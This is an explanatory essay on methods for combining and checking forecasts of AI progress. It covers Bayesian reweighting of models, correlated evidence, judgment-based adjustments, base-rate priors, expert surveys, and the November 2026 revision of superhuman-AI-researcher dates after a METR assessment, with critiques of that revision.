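A forecaster who combines models can use Bayes' rule to base their weights less on opinion and more on evidence. After each event, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the event | 50% | 50% |
| Probability given to the event | 50% | 4% |
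| Product | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Weight after the event happens | 93% | 7% |

The new weights carry over to the next question. If Model A gives a later event a 60% probability and Model B gives it 10%, the combined forecast is 56%, compared with 35% under equal weights. If the event does not happen, Model A's weight drops to 85%.

Events that share a cause should change the models' weights less than the same number of independent events would. Suppose five benchmark results were each twice as likely under Model A as under Model B. Treating the results as independent would raise Model A's weight from 50% to 97%. If the results have a correlation of 0.8, they carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent results, so Model A's weight should rise to about 70%.

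Reweighting also can't distinguish between models with identical interim predictions, such as Jurkovic's and Lifland's versions of the April 2025 forecast when both use the same growth curve.

### When every candidate is wrong

The weights in a combination of models add up to 100% even if all the models are bad. Suppose an event happens that Model A had given a 4% probability and Model B had given 1%. Model A's weight rises from 50% to 80%, even though both models gave the event a low probability. The warning sign is that the combined forecast before the event was only 2.5%.

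One remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that no candidate is right. Suppose the forecaster had reserved 10% and assumed that such an event had a 30% chance if no candidate was right. After the event, Model A would have 34% of the weight, Model B 9%, and "none of these" 57%. Because "none of these" doesn't predict a date, the forecaster should widen the range of dates and look for a better model.

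Without such a reserve, a combined forecast is limited by the assumptions its models share. Bio Anchors and Davidson's 2023 model assumed the same slow algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten gives their medians as 2053 and 2043. The median of any weighted average of the two lies between those dates, so no choice of weights could have produced the date of around 2030 that John Crox reached with measured inputs.

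Adding a model from a different family to a combination helps more than adding another variant of the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress without an explosion, but notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Giving his model even a 20% weight would keep the combined probability of a fast takeoff from approaching 100%.

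### Is agreement between methods evidence?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Model could use time horizons, coding uplift or revenue to estimate what Automated Coder (AC) requires. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. He found this striking because he had guessed the inputs for each method without working out the dates, which the group then calculated. If his guesses had been mostly noise, the dates should have been more spread out.

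A fourth method, rescaling the *AI 2027* scenario to the measured pace of events, gave similar dates. Based on these results, Kokotajlo kept the model's forecast but made it slightly more confident and moved it one month earlier.

The objection is that the three methods share a framework and rely on the same forecaster's guesses. Their agreement is evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Suppose each method's date has a typical error (standard deviation) of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is still about 11 months. The correlation also reduces the typical spread between the dates from 12 months to about 5, whether or not the dates are right.

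The correlation is probably high, because someone who thinks AI is moving fast will tend to guess a short doubling time for uplift, fast revenue growth and a low requirement for AC. The methods also differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC needs, and the same equations produce the rest of the forecast.

Agreement between separately published forecasts can have the same weakness. Naam complains that several well-known charts of an approaching takeoff rely on the same METR data. According to METR, Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model started from the AI Futures Model, so a similar date from both would partly reflect their shared origin.

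The August agreement was still some evidence against a flaw in METR's tasks. Customers' spending does not depend on which tasks METR chose, so such a flaw would probably have pulled the time-horizon date away from the revenue date. But the dates could have agreed even if the equations that all three methods share were wrong. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research far more than those equations had implied, whichever method set the requirement.

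### Adjusting a model by judgment

Many forecasters treat their own judgment as one more model. For *AI 2027*, the later of Lifland's two model dates for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030. He chose a later date to allow for errors he had not found, such as a poor framework or missing factors, and because other rough methods pointed to later dates. In August 2026 he again set his AC date later than the model's, but by a smaller margin, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

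An adjustment is easier to criticize when the forecaster writes it as a rule. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2028. A forecaster who trusts the model 70% and would otherwise say 20% gets 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. A reader can then dispute the 70% or the 20%.

Brendan Halstead used rules of this kind for the time between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The model leaves out AI's effect on chip making, which would shorten that period. He therefore set a maximum for the period in each simulation, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also suspected that some research steps cannot run in parallel, so with 25% probability he set a minimum of six months.

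It is hard to know which way to adjust. Halstead wrote that unknown factors should move his AC median later, but he also listed evidence for an earlier date, including preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks a computer can check. The surprise three months later also pointed to an earlier date.

Past errors don't establish whether forecasts should be moved earlier or later either. The date Bio Anchors forecast was too late. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the AI Futures Project's date for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the new model assumed a smaller speedup from AI before that point. In November 2026, METR estimated that speedup to be much higher. Because corrections have gone in both directions, a forecaster has more reason to widen the range than to shift it by habit.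 A habitual shift can also pull every model toward whatever date the forecaster's colleagues find reasonable.

### Checks that use no AI trend

Davidson's semi-informative priors ignore what AI can do. The method treats each year of research since the field began in 1956 as an attempt that failed, then asks how likely success is in the next few attempts. It generalizes Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of success from a record of past trials. If *p* is the probability one would have given to success in the very first year, *n* is the number of failed years and *k* is the number of years ahead, then:

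chance of success = *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1/*p* − 1)

By the end of 2026, *n* is 70.

| First-year probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's own rule) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 3% |

Laplace's choice of 1 in 2 is too high, since nobody in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success that year. Counting research effort instead of calendar years would raise the chances, because recent years contain far more of it.

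A forecaster can start from these percentages and update them on other evidence. Raising the 2027 figure from 0.6% to 50% takes evidence that is about 170 times as likely if the milestone arrives that year as if it does not. The existence of systems that prove famous conjectures and write most of the code at leading companies may be evidence that strong.

Expert surveys are another check. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 12% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2050, but only 17% of the 4,271 researchers invited took part. Its median was 2059, while the median of a larger survey a year later was 2047. This 12-year shift suggests that survey forecasts change with the news. Both surveys also predate most of the progress described in this section.

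Newer surveys ask narrower questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert gave it only a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster 18%. Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, since many expected that by 2027 anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was similarly cautious in its 2026 forecasts of time horizons.

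Surveys have a better record over one year. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 62% and the result was 82%.

Surveys and personal forecasts depend on the models more than they appear to. Of the five judgment-based forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 review, Cotra's personal one used Bio Anchors with updated inputs, and Holden Karnofsky's drew on several of the reviewed models. The Samotsvety team had moved its dates earlier largely because its members had shifted toward models of that kind. Averaging these forecasts with Bio Anchors would count Bio Anchors several times.

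### The November 2026 recalculation

Forecasts for the automation of AI research were already moving earlier before METR published its Anthropic assessment. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

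Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as meaning that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance in the model even with Kokotajlo's August inputs. They kept the model and its input ranges, discarded the simulations that did not match this speedup, and used the rest to estimate the SAR date. This reweights individual simulations, with each run keeping its full weight or getting none. They also tried several simpler methods.

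| Method | Central date for SAR | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model had considered unlikely |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | No further speedup from automation |
| Research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The later date trusts staff's own estimates of uplift |
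| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speedup from automation |
| Exponential extension of staff's estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate, but growth may be faster than exponential |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the surviving simulations, AI's research taste was usually higher by September 2026, typically equal to a median researcher's. The model also includes the further speedup from automation, which most of the simple methods leave out.

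The group's own forecasts are less precise than any of these dates. All of its forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Many other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks, but they were responding to the same partly redacted report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world and reports that most of them still expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months.

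### Is it sound to filter a model that has just failed?

There is a good case for discarding a model's runs that disagree with a known fact. One outcome that the model gave a 4% chance does not refute it. The forecasters gave their inputs wide ranges because they were unsure of them, and new evidence should narrow those ranges. If the equations are right, Bayes' rule requires discarding the runs that don't match the evidence.

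But the 1.7x speedup is an estimate, and a filter set at 1.7x ignores its uncertainty. METR's range for the total speedup ran from 1.3x to 3x, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is sounder to weight each simulation by how likely METR's findings would be if that simulation were true. In this invented example, most runs start with a small speedup.

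| AI's speedup in the simulation | Share of runs before | Chance of METR's findings | Share of runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 70% | 5% | 34% |
| 1.3x | 26% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.7x | 4% | 40% | 16% |

A strict filter would give the 1.7x runs all the weight. Allowing for error raises their weight from about 4% to 16%, which moves the SAR date earlier by much less than the strict filter would.

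The group's own variations show how fragile the February date is. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the predictions became slower. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means that (speedup − 1) doubled about every 3.3 months, which is already fast, but the runs that matched only the November figure typically grew even faster. Matching a single speedup figure doesn't determine the growth rate, and the date depends heavily on that rate.

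The problem is more serious if the equations themselves caused the miss. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the structure but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. A simulation with a faulty structure can match the November figure for the wrong reason, which would make its predictions for 2027 unreliable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives one such reason. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but he notes that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this compute when they become more productive. According to a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli cites, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental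 compute would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast.

This matters more when the total speedup is small. If progress is twice as fast, dividing by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI, close to the group's 1.7. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, it leaves about 1.05, and the evidence for a feedback loop nearly disappears.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of their own uplift. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implies a speedup of only about 1.3x for each person, and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress. He says the survey asked people to compare frontier models with the older GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so he expects the true speedup to be somewhat higher.

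His objection to the TED-AI forecast is separate. People who expect late dates often think the hard step is the one from automated research to general ability, perhaps because data from other fields are slow to collect. METR studied AI research, so its findings provide no evidence about that step, and a forecaster who accepts SAR in 2027 can still expect TED-AI much later.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates, but he thinks the chance of SAR in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. He argues that past measurements are noisy and that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates become large differences in the date. If SAR needed three more doublings of (speedup − 1) after November 2026, it would arrive in September 2027 with a doubling time of 3.3 months, in February 2028 with 5 months, and in August 2028 with 7 months. He also thinks the requirements for SAR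 could turn out to be different than expected.

His other reason is that he thinks many forecasters were correcting a failure to update months earlier, and he worries that some have now overreacted. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5x speedup in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who had taken that figure seriously would have needed to revise only slightly in November.

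Noise could make SAR arrive earlier or later than expected, but it can still justify a lower probability. A forecast centered on 2027 has almost no room to spread toward earlier dates, so most of the added uncertainty falls in 2028 and after. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR had arrived by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.
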